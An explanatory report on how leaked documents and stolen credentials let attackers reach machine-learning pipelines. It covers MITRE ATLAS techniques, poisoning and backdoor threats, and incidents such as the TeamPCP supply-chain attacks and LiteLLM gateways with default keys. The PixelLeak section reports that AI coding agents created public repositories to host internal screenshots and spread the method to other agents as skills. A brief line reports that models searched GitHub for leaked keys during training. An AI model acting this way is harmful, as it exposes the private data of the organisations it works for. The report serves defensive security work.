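# How leaked documentation and stolen credentials expose machine-learning pipelines

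## ML pipelines and attackers with partial inside access

A machine-learning (ML) pipeline is the set of connected systems an organisation uses to collect data and to train, store, deploy and monitor a model. Besides the finished model, a pipeline produces and stores datasets, definitions of input variables, packaged software and older versions of the model. These are all called artifacts. People and programs access them with credentials, which are passwords, API keys, access tokens or certificates that prove an identity to a system.

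Research on attacking ML models has tended to assume that an attacker either can only query a finished model and see its outputs, or already has a complete copy of it. An intruder who has found an internal design document or a working access token has partial inside access, which fits neither assumption. What the intruder can do with that access depends on which document or token it is and on how the pipeline's systems connect.

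### From a card purchase to a fraud score

A hypothetical payments company uses a model to score each card purchase for the likelihood of fraud. The raw training data consists of records of past purchases, each marked with whether the cardholder later disputed it. The company keeps these records in bulk cloud storage. Every night, a program copies in new records through a service account, an identity that belongs to a program instead of a person. Data engineers read and correct the records through their own accounts.

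The model needs prepared input variables, called features, such as the number of purchases on the card in the past hour or the distance from the last shop. A feature store is a database of these variables, usually kept with the definitions that data scientists write to compute them. The training job uses one service account to read months of old values, and the live fraud service uses another to read the current values for a single card.

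Data scientists try out versions of the model in notebooks (documents that mix code with its results) and on a cluster of training machines. An experiment tracker records the settings, data sources, results and output files of every run, often including the trained model itself. Data scientists log in to the tracker with their own accounts, while training jobs write to it with a token. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on the systems that automate ML development and operation, warns that notebooks and trackers often have permissions broad enough to let an attacker steal data or plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a chosen input.

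When a trained version of a model performs well enough, a data scientist enters it in the model registry, the catalogue from which production systems load models. The registry holds each version's files, number and status, such as "candidate" or "production". A reviewer or an automated test changes the status. The live service has read access and loads whichever version is marked "production", so anyone with credentials to edit the status can change the model in use without touching any other system.

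The software around the model is distributed separately as a container image, which packages a program with the libraries it needs. An automated build system writes these images to a container registry, and the machines that run training jobs and the live service read them from it. *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems from the American non-profit MITRE, describes how an adversary who can write to the registry may overwrite an existing image under its old name, and how both people and automated pipelines may then fetch the altered image as if nothing had changed.

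Automated deployment, called CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery), connects the two registries to production. It tests new code, builds the image, and installs the image and model on the production machines. Careful companies require a person to approve the release before it is installed. The deployment system stores little except configuration and the keys it needs for its work. Those keys let its service account write to the container registry, read the model registry and restart the live service, which is more than most employees can do.

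The last part of the pipeline is the serving endpoint, the network address to which the company's payment application sends each purchase. The endpoint fetches the card's features, runs the model and returns a score. The payment application identifies itself with an API key, and the endpoint uses its own service account to read the feature store and the model registry. The endpoint also logs inputs and scores. The monitoring team checks this log for drift, and the company may later use it as training data. Cardholders never contact the endpoint and see only whether a purchase goes through.

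Each part of this pipeline accepts what the part before it delivers, so someone with a credential for one system can affect others. Some systems also contain credentials for neighbouring systems. A credential's reach is the set of systems and artifacts it opens, either directly or through other credentials found along the way. A job title or a permission labelled "read-only" may be a poor guide to that reach.

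### What an attacker knows and what an attacker may do

Security researchers sort attackers by how much they know about the target. A black-box attacker knows only its public behaviour, a grey-box attacker knows part of its internals, and a white-box attacker knows all of them. For the fraud model, a card thief who learns only from approved and declined purchases is a black-box attacker. Someone who also knows the list of features is a grey-box attacker, and someone with the model file and everything around it is a white-box attacker.

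The terms for attacker access vary somewhat in meaning. MITRE reserves "white-box" for an adversary with complete knowledge of a model's architecture, parameters and output categories. It uses "black-box" for access through an API, and says black-box attacks are generally less effective than white-box ones and need more queries, but require far less access. In its advice on distributing models, it uses "gray-box" narrowly, for an attacker with access to the preprocessing methods, which in the fraud example would be the feature definitions. These definitions all concern the model and do not establish what the attacker can do to the pipeline around it.

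The labels thus combine the attacker's knowledge and capabilities, which Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) separate in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*. Knowledge covers things like the training data or the model's parameters. Capabilities cover what the attacker can alter, such as training samples, their labels or the inputs to the finished model, and whether the attacker can feed the model inputs and observe its outputs. The attacker's goal is the third part of their scheme. They add that papers usually treat knowledge and capabilities as present or absent, while in practice there are levels of access.

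Attacks differ in the knowledge and access they require. In white-box evasion, the attacker uses knowledge of the model to craft an input that the model misjudges, and needs no access beyond the ability to submit that input. In poisoning, the attacker corrupts training data so that the model learns badly. This requires a way to change the data, which knowledge of the model doesn't provide. The attacker may not need stolen credentials to do this. For example, a card thief's own purchases end up in the fraud model's training data. To use a backdoor planted through the training data, the attacker must be able to change the data first and submit the triggering input later.

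Four things an intruder might hold show how far knowledge and permission can come apart in the fraud pipeline.

| What the intruder holds | Knowledge at the start | What the systems permit | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked design document | Features, software and storage locations, as of the document's date | Only what any customer can do | Grey-box |
| Read-only token for the experiment tracker | Little, but more with every run read | Reading runs and output files | Grey-box; white-box for the model if its file is among them |
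| Deployment key | Perhaps almost none | Replacing software or a model in production | Grey-box |
| Administrator account | Perhaps little, with everything open to read | Reading, changing, deleting and granting access | White-box |

The document and the deployment key both give an attacker partial inside access, but of very different kinds. Someone who reads the document may understand the fraud model well and still have no access to it. Someone who holds the key can replace the model without knowing any of its parameters, but may not know which of several hundred services scores purchases. The company can revoke the key within minutes, but then has to find out what its holder installed. It can't revoke the document, so it can only change what the document describes or wait for it to go out of date.

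Intruders can also use either knowledge or permission to gain the other. Permission to read gives them knowledge as soon as they use it, which is why the tracker token has two labels in the table. A document containing a password gives permission to anyone who reads it. A classification of intruders by label alone may therefore be wrong an hour later.

### The survey's three phases

*Towards Secure MLOps* describes intelligence gathering as a process that typically moves from black-box reconnaissance through grey-box discovery to white-box collection.

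In the black-box phase, attackers read conference papers, technical blogs and vulnerability reports, scan for exposed systems, and search app stores and the target's websites. They interact with the model only through public interfaces and infer its properties from its outputs and response times. Even with this limited access, they can attempt model extraction, which means building a copy of the model from its answers to many queries.

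The survey's grey-box phase begins when attackers gain partial internal access. They use compromised credentials or leaked documentation to map the target's ML artifacts, including software stacks, feature stores and deployment pipelines. They identify the model's family and possible outputs, and tailor their attack to the model. If the target is a language model, they also try to extract its hidden instructions and study its confidence scores.

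In the white-box phase, attackers have comprehensive access, often through an insider's role or a compromised administrative credential. They can take models, datasets and operating records from internal repositories, and learn how the training data is distributed and which settings the developers chose. With that knowledge, they can calculate precisely which change to an input will mislead the model.

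The sequence is useful because it treats partial insiders as a separate category and because its middle phase identifies the right objects. An intruder in the fraud pipeline makes real progress by learning that a feature store exists and where it is. The sequence is weaker as evidence of how intrusions unfold. The survey cites entries in MITRE's catalogue for its sentence on credentials and documentation, but it gives no count of intrusions that passed through the three phases. An attacker can also skip two of the phases by stealing an administrator's password on the first day.

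The phases have the same problem as the labels. The survey presents them as stages of knowledge, but an attacker often moves from the second to the third by getting a better credential, which gives them more permissions. The deployment key belongs to the grey-box phase because it is a compromised credential without administrator rights, yet its holder can already alter production. The survey itself cites research by IBM's X-Force team on commercial ML platforms, in which valid credentials were enough to poison training data and steal models.

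### The matching entries in MITRE's catalogue

ATLAS divides the same behaviour into smaller parts. It groups techniques (what attackers do) under tactics (why they do it). Since September 2025, it has also rated each technique's maturity, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines as the level of evidence behind the technique's use. A technique is "Feasible" if it has worked in a research or academic setting, "Demonstrated" if it has succeeded in a red-team exercise or a similar trial on a realistic system, and "Realized" if actual attackers have used it. Three techniques in the 2026.07 release cover most of what the survey calls the grey-box phase.

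Valid Accounts (AML.T0012) is the abuse of credentials for existing accounts, whether a username and password or an API key for an AI service. MITRE lists it under Initial Access and Privilege Escalation and rates it Realized. According to the entry, a stolen credential may let the adversary find more AI artifacts and may also bring greater privileges, such as write access to artifacts in development or production. These two consequences correspond to the two axes above.

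Unsecured Credentials (AML.T0055) covers an adversary's search for badly stored credentials on a system they have already compromised. The entry mentions plaintext files, environment variables (settings that a program reads when it starts) and private keys. It belongs to the tactic Credential Access and is rated Realized. This technique is the main reason a credential can give an attacker more access than its formal permissions allow. An attacker who uses a token to get into a machine can find another token stored there.

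Adversaries map a pipeline through Discover AI Artifacts (AML.T0007), searching private sources for the software that trains and deploys models, the systems that manage training and test data, container registries, code repositories and collections of models. A related technique, Acquire Public AI Artifacts, covers searches for similar material in public sources. The distinction between public and private sources is a reasonable boundary between black-box and grey-box work. Data from Information Repositories (AML.T0036) covers internal documents, and its examples include the document-sharing systems SharePoint and Confluence.

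Since 2022, MITRE's ATLAS catalogue has had tactics for much of what attackers do after first gaining access, such as Discovery and Collection, but it had none specifically for moving from one system to another. On 27 October 2025, MITRE added a sixteenth tactic, Lateral Movement (AML.TA0015), for adversaries who move through an AI environment to gain control of other systems in it. The description lists model registries, experiment trackers, vector databases (which store text or images so that programs can search them by meaning), notebooks and training pipelines as possible targets. It also includes AI agents because they commonly have more permissions than ordinary user accounts.

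Lateral Movement includes a technique in which an intruder uses a stolen application access token instead of logging in. Programs ordinarily identify themselves to AI services with these tokens, and nobody enters a second factor when a program connects. Valid Accounts is not listed under Lateral Movement, so an analyst describing an intruder's path from tracker to registry may need entries from several tactics.

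MITRE rates Valid Accounts and Unsecured Credentials as Realized, but in the 2026.07 release it rated Discover AI Artifacts and the use of stolen access tokens for lateral movement as only Demonstrated. It therefore had firmer evidence that attackers steal and use credentials for AI systems than that they then map a pipeline from the inside. The ratings don't show how often a technique is used, and the Realized rating for Valid Accounts covers the theft of a chatbot API key as well as the theft of a deployment key. Defenses are less well documented. The Valid Accounts page in D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of countermeasures, repeats the ATLAS definition and does not yet link any defensive artifacts to it.

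### How much access outsiders really have

Attackers with partial inside access matter more if outsiders usually have little access to ML systems. To test whether outsiders do, Grosse and her co-authors used an anonymous questionnaire of 43 questions, which 271 people who work with AI models or their data answered between April and July 2023. The researchers recruited participants through social media, personal contacts and online communities of practitioners, and did not pay them. They asked, among other things, whether a third party could access a project's training data, model, model inputs and model outputs. They then compared the answers with the assumptions in academic papers on six kinds of attack.

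According to the survey, research is often "too generous with the attacker". Of the respondents, 75.5% said that third parties had no access to the model, and 71.6% said the same of the training data. The most common arrangement, reported by 32.8%, let outsiders submit inputs and see outputs but nothing else. Another 25.1% allowed no access at all. Only 4.1% reported the combination of access needed for white-box evasion, compared with 34.6% for black-box evasion.

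Attack research also assumes quantities that are uncommon in practice. Of the poisoning papers that Grosse and colleagues drew on, 13 assumed that the attacker alters between 10% and 30% of the training data. Fewer than 10.7% of respondents took a share in that range from public sources, where an outsider might tamper with it. Many black-box evasion attacks need between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents set a limit in that range. Organisations tended to allow no queries, fewer than 100, or an unlimited number. Even so, for each of the six kinds of attack, some respondents' systems met the required conditions.

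These figures may understate what an intruder with a stolen credential can reach, because the questions concerned access that organisations give to third parties. The researchers caution that real attack surfaces may be larger. The training job, the registry's reviewers and the deployment system can still reach a model that is closed to the public, and so can anyone who has one of their keys. White-box assumptions that give an outsider too much access may therefore be about right for such an intruder. The survey did not ask about leaks or stolen credentials, so it does not show how often this happens. It also relies on self-reports from volunteers, mostly at companies with headquarters in North America or Europe, and the researchers excluded people who worked only with tools like ChatGPT. The results therefore apply better to a company that trains its own fraud model than to one that rents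 a language model from another company.

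## How internal documentation leaks and what it gives away

Companies document much more about their ML pipelines than they disclose. Engineers need design notes to maintain the systems, annotators need instructions to label data consistently, and reviewers need screenshots to approve changes. The value of this material to an outsider depends on what it describes and how soon it goes out of date.

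### What each kind of document discloses

| Material | What it discloses | Later step it makes easier | How long it stays true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture and design notes | Which systems exist and how they connect | Choosing a target and a route to it | Years for the layout, months for details |
| Source code and configuration | Exact checks, thresholds and software versions | Looking for flaws without touching the target | Weeks or months for single files, longer for the structure |
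| Data schemas and feature definitions | What the model receives as input | Crafting inputs that the model misjudges, or building a copy of it | Until the company redesigns the inputs, often a year or more |
| Labelling instructions | How staff decide borderline cases | Getting false examples past reviewers | Often years |
| Naming conventions | How systems and files get their names | Finding systems that the company has not announced | Often years |
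| Screenshots and tickets | Unfinished work, known faults, customer records | Posing as a colleague, or using a fault before its repair | Days to months, but years for personal data |

The durations are rough estimates that mostly reflect how much other work depends on the thing described. A programmer can rewrite a function in the fraud service in an afternoon, but renaming the company's storage locations would break every program that uses the old names. A naming convention may therefore outlast several versions of the model. Labelling instructions last for a similar reason. If the company changes them, new labels no longer agree with old ones, and staff must relabel the old data or accept the inconsistency.

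A recent leak gives some idea of how fast source code ages. In May 2026, an intruder copied private code from the French security company CrowdSec. The company found out in September and wrote that most of the code had "evolved significantly" over those four months (CrowdSec, 2026). It had an interest in saying so, and code can change a great deal while its design stays the same.

Feature definitions are most useful to someone who wants to fool the model. A thief who learns that the fraud model counts purchases on a card in the past hour has a reason to wait between purchases. Labelling instructions are more useful for poisoning the training data. In the fraud pipeline, they might state how long the company waits for a dispute before marking a purchase legitimate, and which purchases a person checks by hand. An attacker could infer from this which false examples staff would accept.

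Tickets, which staff file to report faults and request changes, describe problems the company has not fixed yet and show who usually asks whom for what. An intruder may get many kinds of material at once. The attackers who breached the AI-training contractor Mercor took Slack messages, tickets and source code, according to the security firm Halborn.

### Screenshots published by coding agents

On 29 September 2026, the security vendor Glow described an accidental leak that involved no intruder. Glow's *PixelLeak* reports more than 13,000 internal images in over 900 public repositories on GitHub, the website where many programmers store and share code. The images came from developers at "over 300 organizations", including a leading AI lab. *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026) gives the number of firms as 343.

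In the cases that Glow investigated, a developer had asked an AI coding agent to show that a visual change worked. The reviewers needed pictures from before and after the change. GitHub accepts image uploads for a review only through a web browser, but coding agents work through text commands. Images stored in a private repository showed up as broken in the review, so the agents put the pictures in a public repository and linked to them.

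Glow reproduced this by testing Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with the Opus 5 model on a copy of the game Minesweeper. The developer in the test asked for a new header colour and a way to see the result. The agent reasoned that reviewers needed to see the images and that the private repository could not display them, so it created a public repository for two screenshots. Glow considers this reasoning representative of what agents did at many of the affected organisations.

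At one manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, an agent published screenshots of an internal billing screen that showed a utility company's billing records. The screenshots were still online when Glow contacted the manufacturer. About a third of the organisations had developers who ran gitshot, a small open-source program that publishes screenshots for code reviews. At several large organisations, the agent had found gitshot on its own.

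The habit could also spread between agents. At one software vendor, agents working for several engineers began publishing screenshots in early July. Within a week, more than a dozen agents had saved the method as a skill, a reusable set of instructions. They uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, along with written summaries of features weeks or months from release.

Security teams missed the images partly because, in 93% of cases, the repository belonged to an employee's own username and was outside the company's GitHub organisation. Programs that search for leaked secrets also tend to read only text. Glow's examples mostly show billing screens, payment consoles and unreleased products, so the study is better evidence of a new way for information to leak than of leaked ML documentation. A screenshot of the fraud team's experiment tracker could leak in the same way, exposing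 feature names and storage addresses.

### Publishing mistakes and open settings

Claude Code's source code had leaked six months earlier. Anthropic included a source map in version 2.1.88, which it published on npm, a public registry of software packages. Companies often compress programs before release, which makes them very hard to read, and a source map is a debugging file that links the compressed code to the original. The security researcher Chaofan Shou found the file on 31 March 2026, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026). *Inside Claude Code* dates the release to 30 March.

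The map file pointed to an archive of nearly 2,000 files and 500,000 lines of code on Anthropic's own cloud storage, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). Anthropic removed the package, but by then GitHub users had copied the code more than 40,000 times. The company called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said it exposed no customer data or credentials.

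The files contained the program around the model, including its agent architecture, tool integrations and execution logic (SiliconANGLE, 2026). They also exposed unannounced features. According to the security site BeyondMachines, one of these, "Undercover Mode", was meant to stop the AI from revealing internal codenames when Anthropic employees worked on open-source projects.

BeyondMachines counts this as Anthropic's second major leak in five days. On 26 March, a wrong setting in the company's web content management system had exposed about 3,000 unpublished items, including draft blog posts and details of an unreleased model. Outside analysts reported that an earlier version of Claude Code had shipped with a similar map file in February 2025. If they are right, the release process missed a known mistake a year later.

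A misconfigured code repository caused an older leak at Clearview AI, an American company that sells facial recognition to police forces. In 2020, the repository required a password but let anyone register an account, so a quick check for password protection would have found nothing wrong. An outside researcher registered and found the company's source code, copies of its apps and working credentials. MITRE's catalogue includes the incident as a case study.

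### Source code taken from developers' accounts

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a collection of free software for building user interfaces. Installing one of these versions ran code that stole credentials from the developer's machine. This was a supply-chain attack, in which attackers compromise a shared component to reach the people who use it. The victims included CrowdSec, the French AI company Mistral, and OpenAI. OpenAI reported unauthorised access to a limited set of its internal code.

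TeamPCP, the group behind the attack, offered what it said were 450 Mistral repositories for up to $25,000, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. The group described about five gigabytes of code for training, fine-tuning, testing and delivering models. If that description is accurate, a buyer could learn how Mistral's models get from training to production. But the figures come from the sellers, and a large number of repositories may mean little. CrowdSec said of its own leak that the number of repositories mostly reflected how it had divided up its code.

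Mistral confirmed that the attackers had compromised a code management system, but said that the affected data was not part of its core repositories and that its hosted services, user data and research environments were safe. Mistral AI's advisory, *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026), concerns the contaminated packages that reached customers. It traces the incident to one developer's device and does not mention stolen repositories. Mistral closed the investigation on 14 May.

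Four months later, on 17 September, someone posted an offer titled "Selling mistral.ai Source Code" on a criminal forum. Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source* that Mistral denied any intrusion into its systems. Amir (2026) reports in *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* that the code on sale closely resembled the material from May. Both accounts can be true, because a company has no way to recall copies of its old code, and they can still be sold without a new breach.

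CrowdSec's code leaked through the account of an employee who had just left. The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026) reports that the company had kept his GitHub access open so he could finish some work. An intruder used a token from his account to copy about 170 private repositories on 22 May. CrowdSec removed the account three days later but did not learn of the copying until 16 September, when the code appeared on a forum.

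In its first statement, on 17 September, the company said that no client data had leaked. A day later it reported that the files contained the email addresses of 83 users, kept by its data science team, and personal details of 51 potential investors. Code repositories often hold leftover data like this, and a company may not know what has leaked until someone has read all the files.

In May 2026, GitHub began investigating unauthorised access to its internal repositories after TeamPCP listed them for sale, The Hacker News (2026) reported.

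### Why a hidden address is not an access control

Companies sometimes leave a test system without a login because nobody outside knows its address. Suppose the fraud team runs a trial version of its model this way, and the address contains the names of a team, a project and a release. With 20 possible teams, 12 projects and 10 releases, there are

20 × 12 × 10 = 2,400

possible addresses. A leaked naming convention that fixes the team and the project leaves

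1 × 1 × 10 = 10.

An outsider who tries addresses in random order, without repeating any, needs about 1,200 attempts on average to find the right one among 2,400, and between five and six to find it among ten. At one attempt every ten seconds, trying all 2,400 takes 6 hours and 40 minutes, while trying all ten takes less than two minutes. Even a leak that discloses only the team name cuts the possibilities to 120. The averages assume that every option is equally likely, but real names follow habits, so an outsider would probably need fewer attempts.

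The leak also makes the search harder to notice. Suppose the company's alarm goes off after 50 failed requests. An outsider with 2,400 addresses to try would set it off about 98% of the time, but one with only ten would never set it off, because they can fail at most nine times.

A long random address is impractical to guess. With 128 random bits, there are about 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities, and knowing the naming convention doesn't narrow them down. But the address works as a password, and people don't treat it as one. It appears in browser histories, server logs, chat messages and screenshots. Outsiders could download the Claude Code archive, for example, once a published file contained its location.

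An access control checks who is asking, so it can admit one person and refuse another, record each visit under a name, and end one employee's access without affecting anyone else's. A hidden address does none of this, and if it leaks, the company has to move the system and tell everyone who uses it. If the trial model had required a login, the outsider with ten possible addresses would have found a login page, which would still be useful to someone with a stolen password.

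### The argument over secrecy

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published a list of requirements for military ciphers. One was that a cipher system should not need to be secret and should cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. Only the key, a short piece of information that the users can easily change, has to stay secret. Engineers now apply Kerckhoffs's principle well beyond ciphers. For the fraud pipeline, it means that someone who has read every design document should still need a credential to read the data or replace the model.

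The main argument for the principle is that a company can replace a leaked password far more easily than a leaked architecture. The design is also likely to get out eventually, because many people need to know it, including contractors and employees who later leave. And if few people see the design, it gets little criticism.

It is reasonable to keep design notes private, because doing so slows an intruder down. Someone who doesn't know where the feature store is has to search for it, and searching produces failed requests that a monitoring team can notice. If a stolen token expires after an hour and mapping the pipeline takes a day, the missing documentation may determine whether the intruder can use the token before it expires. This doesn't justify leaving out the login, because the delay ends without warning when a document leaks. CrowdSec didn't know for 117 days that someone had its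 code, and by then someone had already tried to use a credential found in it.

A company can follow Kerckhoffs's principle and still keep its documents private, because the principle only limits what security may depend on. The disagreement is over how secrecy affects behaviour, since critics suspect that a team that believes its system is hidden will put off protecting it properly. The Clearview case suggests that even a team that sets up a login may not check whether it keeps anyone out.

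Leaks are a particular problem for ML systems that detect fraud or attacks, because these systems are protected partly by rules that outsiders don't know. CrowdSec collects reports of attacks from its users' servers and puts the offending internet addresses on a shared blocklist. The leaked code contained the secret thresholds for listing an address, such as the number of detections required. An attacker who knew them might try to get a harmless address blocked.

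CrowdSec says that, as far as it knows, this still can't be done. According to The Hacker News, the company argues that an attacker would need tens of detections from tens of trusted servers on tens of separate networks, at great cost. CrowdSec can also change the thresholds, and often does. If the company is right, its blocklist meets Kerckhoffs's standard, because the rule is hard to satisfy even for someone who knows it, and the secret part is easy to replace.

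A leak may weaken the fraud model more than the blocklist. If nobody reviews purchases below a certain amount, a thief who learns the amount can easily avoid review by staying under it. The company can change the amount after a leak, much as it would change a password, but changing the features is harder because it means rewriting their definitions and retraining the model.

### Controls on documents

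Classification means labelling documents by the harm their release would cause, so that staff know how to handle them. Companies tend to give source code a high label and treat a page of naming rules as routine, although the naming rules may stay accurate longer. The label should also cover copies in other forms, so a screenshot of a restricted system is restricted too, even if an agent took it for a colleague to review.

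Giving people access only to what they need limits what any one account can leak. Annotators, for example, need the labelling instructions but not the storage addresses. CrowdSec's former employee had some work to finish, and limiting his account to the repositories for that work might have kept the intruder from reaching most of the 170. The company had already removed his other access, which it says is why it saw no suspicious activity in its cloud systems.

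A link that opens a document for anyone who has it relies on its address, usually a long random one, staying secret. An expiry date limits how long a forwarded or stolen link works. Setting one by default makes sense because people rarely remember to close a link after a project ends. Expiry doesn't affect copies already downloaded, so sensitive documents should also require a login.

Scanning before publication catches mistakes while the company can still correct them. For software packages, a release system can compare the contents with a list of permitted files and stop if it finds anything else. This check would have caught the Claude Code map file without anyone having to recognise it as dangerous. For images, the scanner must be able to read text in pictures, and it will miss any posted elsewhere if it searches only the company's own repositories. Glow recommends starting with the people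 who contribute to private code, including those who have left, and checking their personal accounts. It also recommends checking files attached to software releases, which don't appear in a repository's ordinary file list.

Companies can also stop coding agents from working unattended. Glow's researchers say that most agents have a setting for this and that the security team should control it (Markovic, 2026, *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*). Supervising the agents uses up some of the time they save. Giving them a private place to upload screenshots might work better, since they published the images only because they had no other way to show them to reviewers.

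A company that publishes research and model documentation does so deliberately and can weigh the risk in advance. MITRE advises organisations to limit what they release about the technology behind their products and about models in production. But publication also lets other researchers check the results and find faults, and it lets customers learn where a model performs badly before they rely on it.

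Most of these benefits come from the method, the test results and the known weaknesses. An intruder gains more from operational details such as storage locations, internal names, software versions and exact thresholds, which readers of a paper seldom need. The fraud team could disclose that its model uses purchase frequency and report how often it wrongly blocks customers of different ages, without publishing the time window used to measure that frequency or the address of the feature store. CrowdSec had divided its work in roughly this way, making its detection engine public and keeping its thresholds private.

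## How credentials for ML systems are exposed

Leaked code sometimes contains working credentials, as Clearview AI's repository did. Attackers can also obtain credentials without a leaked document, through malicious software packages, unpatched servers and unchanged default passwords. ML teams can lose a lot this way because their work depends on many systems.

### Why ML teams hold so many credentials

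A simple website may need only a database password and a few keys for outside services. To train one version of the fraud model, a data scientist needs access to the card records, the feature store, the experiment tracker, the training cluster, and perhaps an outside service that sells data about stolen cards. Each has its own login or key. Data scientists can't always say in advance which data an experiment will need, so administrators may give them broad access that lasts for months.

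Notebooks spread these credentials further because they save the output of each piece of code alongside the code. If a data scientist prints a connection setting while debugging, the password in it stays in the file until someone clears the output or reruns the code. Until then, any colleague who receives the notebook also gets the password.

Jobs on shared training machines often get their keys through environment variables. All the code in a job can usually read these variables, including libraries that the data scientist has never looked at. For example, a charting library could read a key meant for the feature store.

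Companies that use language models from several providers often install a gateway, a program that passes requests from the company's applications to the providers. Without a gateway, a company with 30 applications that each use four providers may have to manage 120 copies of provider keys. With a gateway, it stores four provider keys in one place and gives each application a key that works only at the gateway. This makes keys easier to replace and spending easier to track, but an intruder who takes over the gateway gets all four provider keys. The cloud security company Wiz warns in *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* that a single compromise can also give access to the services behind the gateway.

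LiteLLM, one of the most common gateways, is an open-source program that lets applications use more than 100 language models through one interface. Wiz found it in roughly a third of the cloud environments in its data, according to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise*.

### Keys saved in code

Developers sometimes type a key straight into a program because that is the quickest way to get it working, then forget to remove it before they share the code. Deleting the key later doesn't solve the problem, because version-control software such as Git keeps earlier versions of every file, and anyone who copies the repository can still find the key in its history. The owner has to revoke the key.

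Searching public code for keys takes little skill, and AI models have done it too. OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that its models had searched GitHub for leaked API keys during training (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI Says Its Models Searched GitHub for Leaked API Keys During Training*).

A private repository protects a key only while the code stays private. In May 2026, TeamPCP, the group behind the TanStack attack, claimed to have compromised at least 3,800 of GitHub's own repositories. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), it got in after a GitHub developer installed a code extension containing the group's malware. There is also a market for access to code. The group's self-described spokesperson told KrebsOnSecurity that he had returned to hacking a year earlier because he needed help making money from some GitHub credentials.

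### Passwords that an internal assistant can retrieve

Employees also write passwords into setup guides, tickets and meeting notes. Such a page may go unread for years in a document system with poor search, but an internal AI assistant makes it much easier to find.

Many of these assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A program copies the company's documents into a database. When an employee asks a question, the program finds the passages that seem most relevant and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer. If one of those passages contains a password, the answer may contain it too.

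MITRE's ATLAS catalogue lists a technique called RAG Credential Harvesting (AML.T0082), in which an adversary who already has access to a language model on the victim's system uses it to collect credentials from internal documents. The company put those documents into the database that the model searches without noticing the credentials in them.

The damage depends largely on whose permissions the assistant applies. If it searches through a service account that can read everything, and nothing checks what the person asking may read, someone with an annotator's stolen login could obtain a password from an engineering page that the annotator can't open. If the assistant applies the annotator's own permissions, the intruder gets only what the annotator could have found by hand, though much faster. Deleting a password from the original page may not be enough, because the copy stays in the database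 until the program updates it.

### Gateways that accept the example key

LiteLLM's setup guide includes an example master key, the key that gives administrator access. In February 2026, Wiz used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to find LiteLLM gateways and tested whether they accepted the example key. Of the 3,074 gateways it found, 294 (9.6%) did. Wiz published the result in September.

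The 294 gateways had two faults, as The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026) explains. On 191 of them, the operator had set no key, so they would have accepted any key. Only the other 103, or 3.4% of the total, used the example key. Before version 1.82.0-stable, LiteLLM gave full administrator rights to every request if the gateway had no master key.

Anyone with these rights can read the stored key for every model provider and see the prompts and replies that pass through the gateway. The keys alone are enough for LLMjacking, which means running language models at the victim's expense. In Wiz's tests, an administrator could also obtain the cloud credentials of the machine running the gateway. No one has reported an attacker doing this to a real company.

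Wiz and LiteLLM disagree about who should prevent this. LiteLLM trusts administrators by design, and its security policy excludes attacks that depend on a setup mistake, such as failing to set a master key. Wiz argues that companies should protect gateways as carefully as their most important systems. Operators can fix the problem themselves by changing the key, which doesn't require an upgrade. But so many of them make the same mistake that it would be more effective for the software to refuse to start with the example key. On 9 September, the setup guide still contained that key, under an instruction to replace it.

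The test covered only gateways that anyone on the internet could reach, so it gives no estimate for those on private company networks. It also doesn't show whether the situation has improved. A second scan in August found more than 85,000 instances, but Wiz thinks most were test systems or honeypots, which are decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers.

### Malware and unpatched servers

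Credential-stealing malware searches a computer for saved passwords, key files and the browser data that keeps a user logged in, and sends what it finds to the attacker. On a data scientist's laptop, it may find keys for much of the pipeline. Servers are also good targets because programs that run unattended need ready access to their credentials.

On 30 November 2026, the security firm CloudSEK described a largely automated campaign against such servers. According to CloudSEK's *React2Keys*, one attacker took more than 50,000 credentials from over 19,000 victims, and the firm linked the intrusions to more than 400 organisations. The stolen credentials gave access to AI platforms, cloud accounts, databases, payment systems and cryptocurrency services. The attacker got in through React2Shell, a flaw in website-building software. The flaw had been public for about a year. The main run lasted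 ten days, from 9 to 19 November, according to ThreatRoundup's *React2Keys* (2026).

CloudSEK got its figures from a 1.9-million-line log of stolen data, which it recovered by getting into the attacker's systems. The figures therefore describe actual thefts, while Wiz counted gateways that were vulnerable to theft. CloudSEK's figures average fewer than three credentials per server. The total includes many kinds of credential, so it isn't clear how many gave access to ML systems, and some of the keys in the log may have already expired.

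Some of the stolen AI credentials worked. The attacker's software tested each key and ranked it by value. ThreatRoundup reports that the attacker used stolen Claude Code tokens to run AI requests billed to the victims. The attacker also used stolen cloud accounts to pay for more scanning, which led to further thefts. Updating a server fixes the flaw, but the attacker still has every key taken before the update.

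### TeamPCP and its method

The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026 shows how one stolen credential can lead to thousands more. Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* attributes it to TeamPCP, a group that had been attacking open-source software since late 2025. Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google, described TeamPCP to KrebsOnSecurity as a community of skilled individuals with one clear centre, "not a structured criminal crew with a single operator".

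TeamPCP's main method, as in the TanStack attack, is to hide malware in a programming tool and steal credentials from the people who install it. If those include credentials for publishing software, the group uses them to hide malware in that software and repeats the process. It automated part of this work with a self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud. After the code for the third version appeared online in May 2026, TeamPCP offered $1,000 to whoever used it for the largest supply-chain attack, and scored entrants by how often people downloaded the packages they had compromised.

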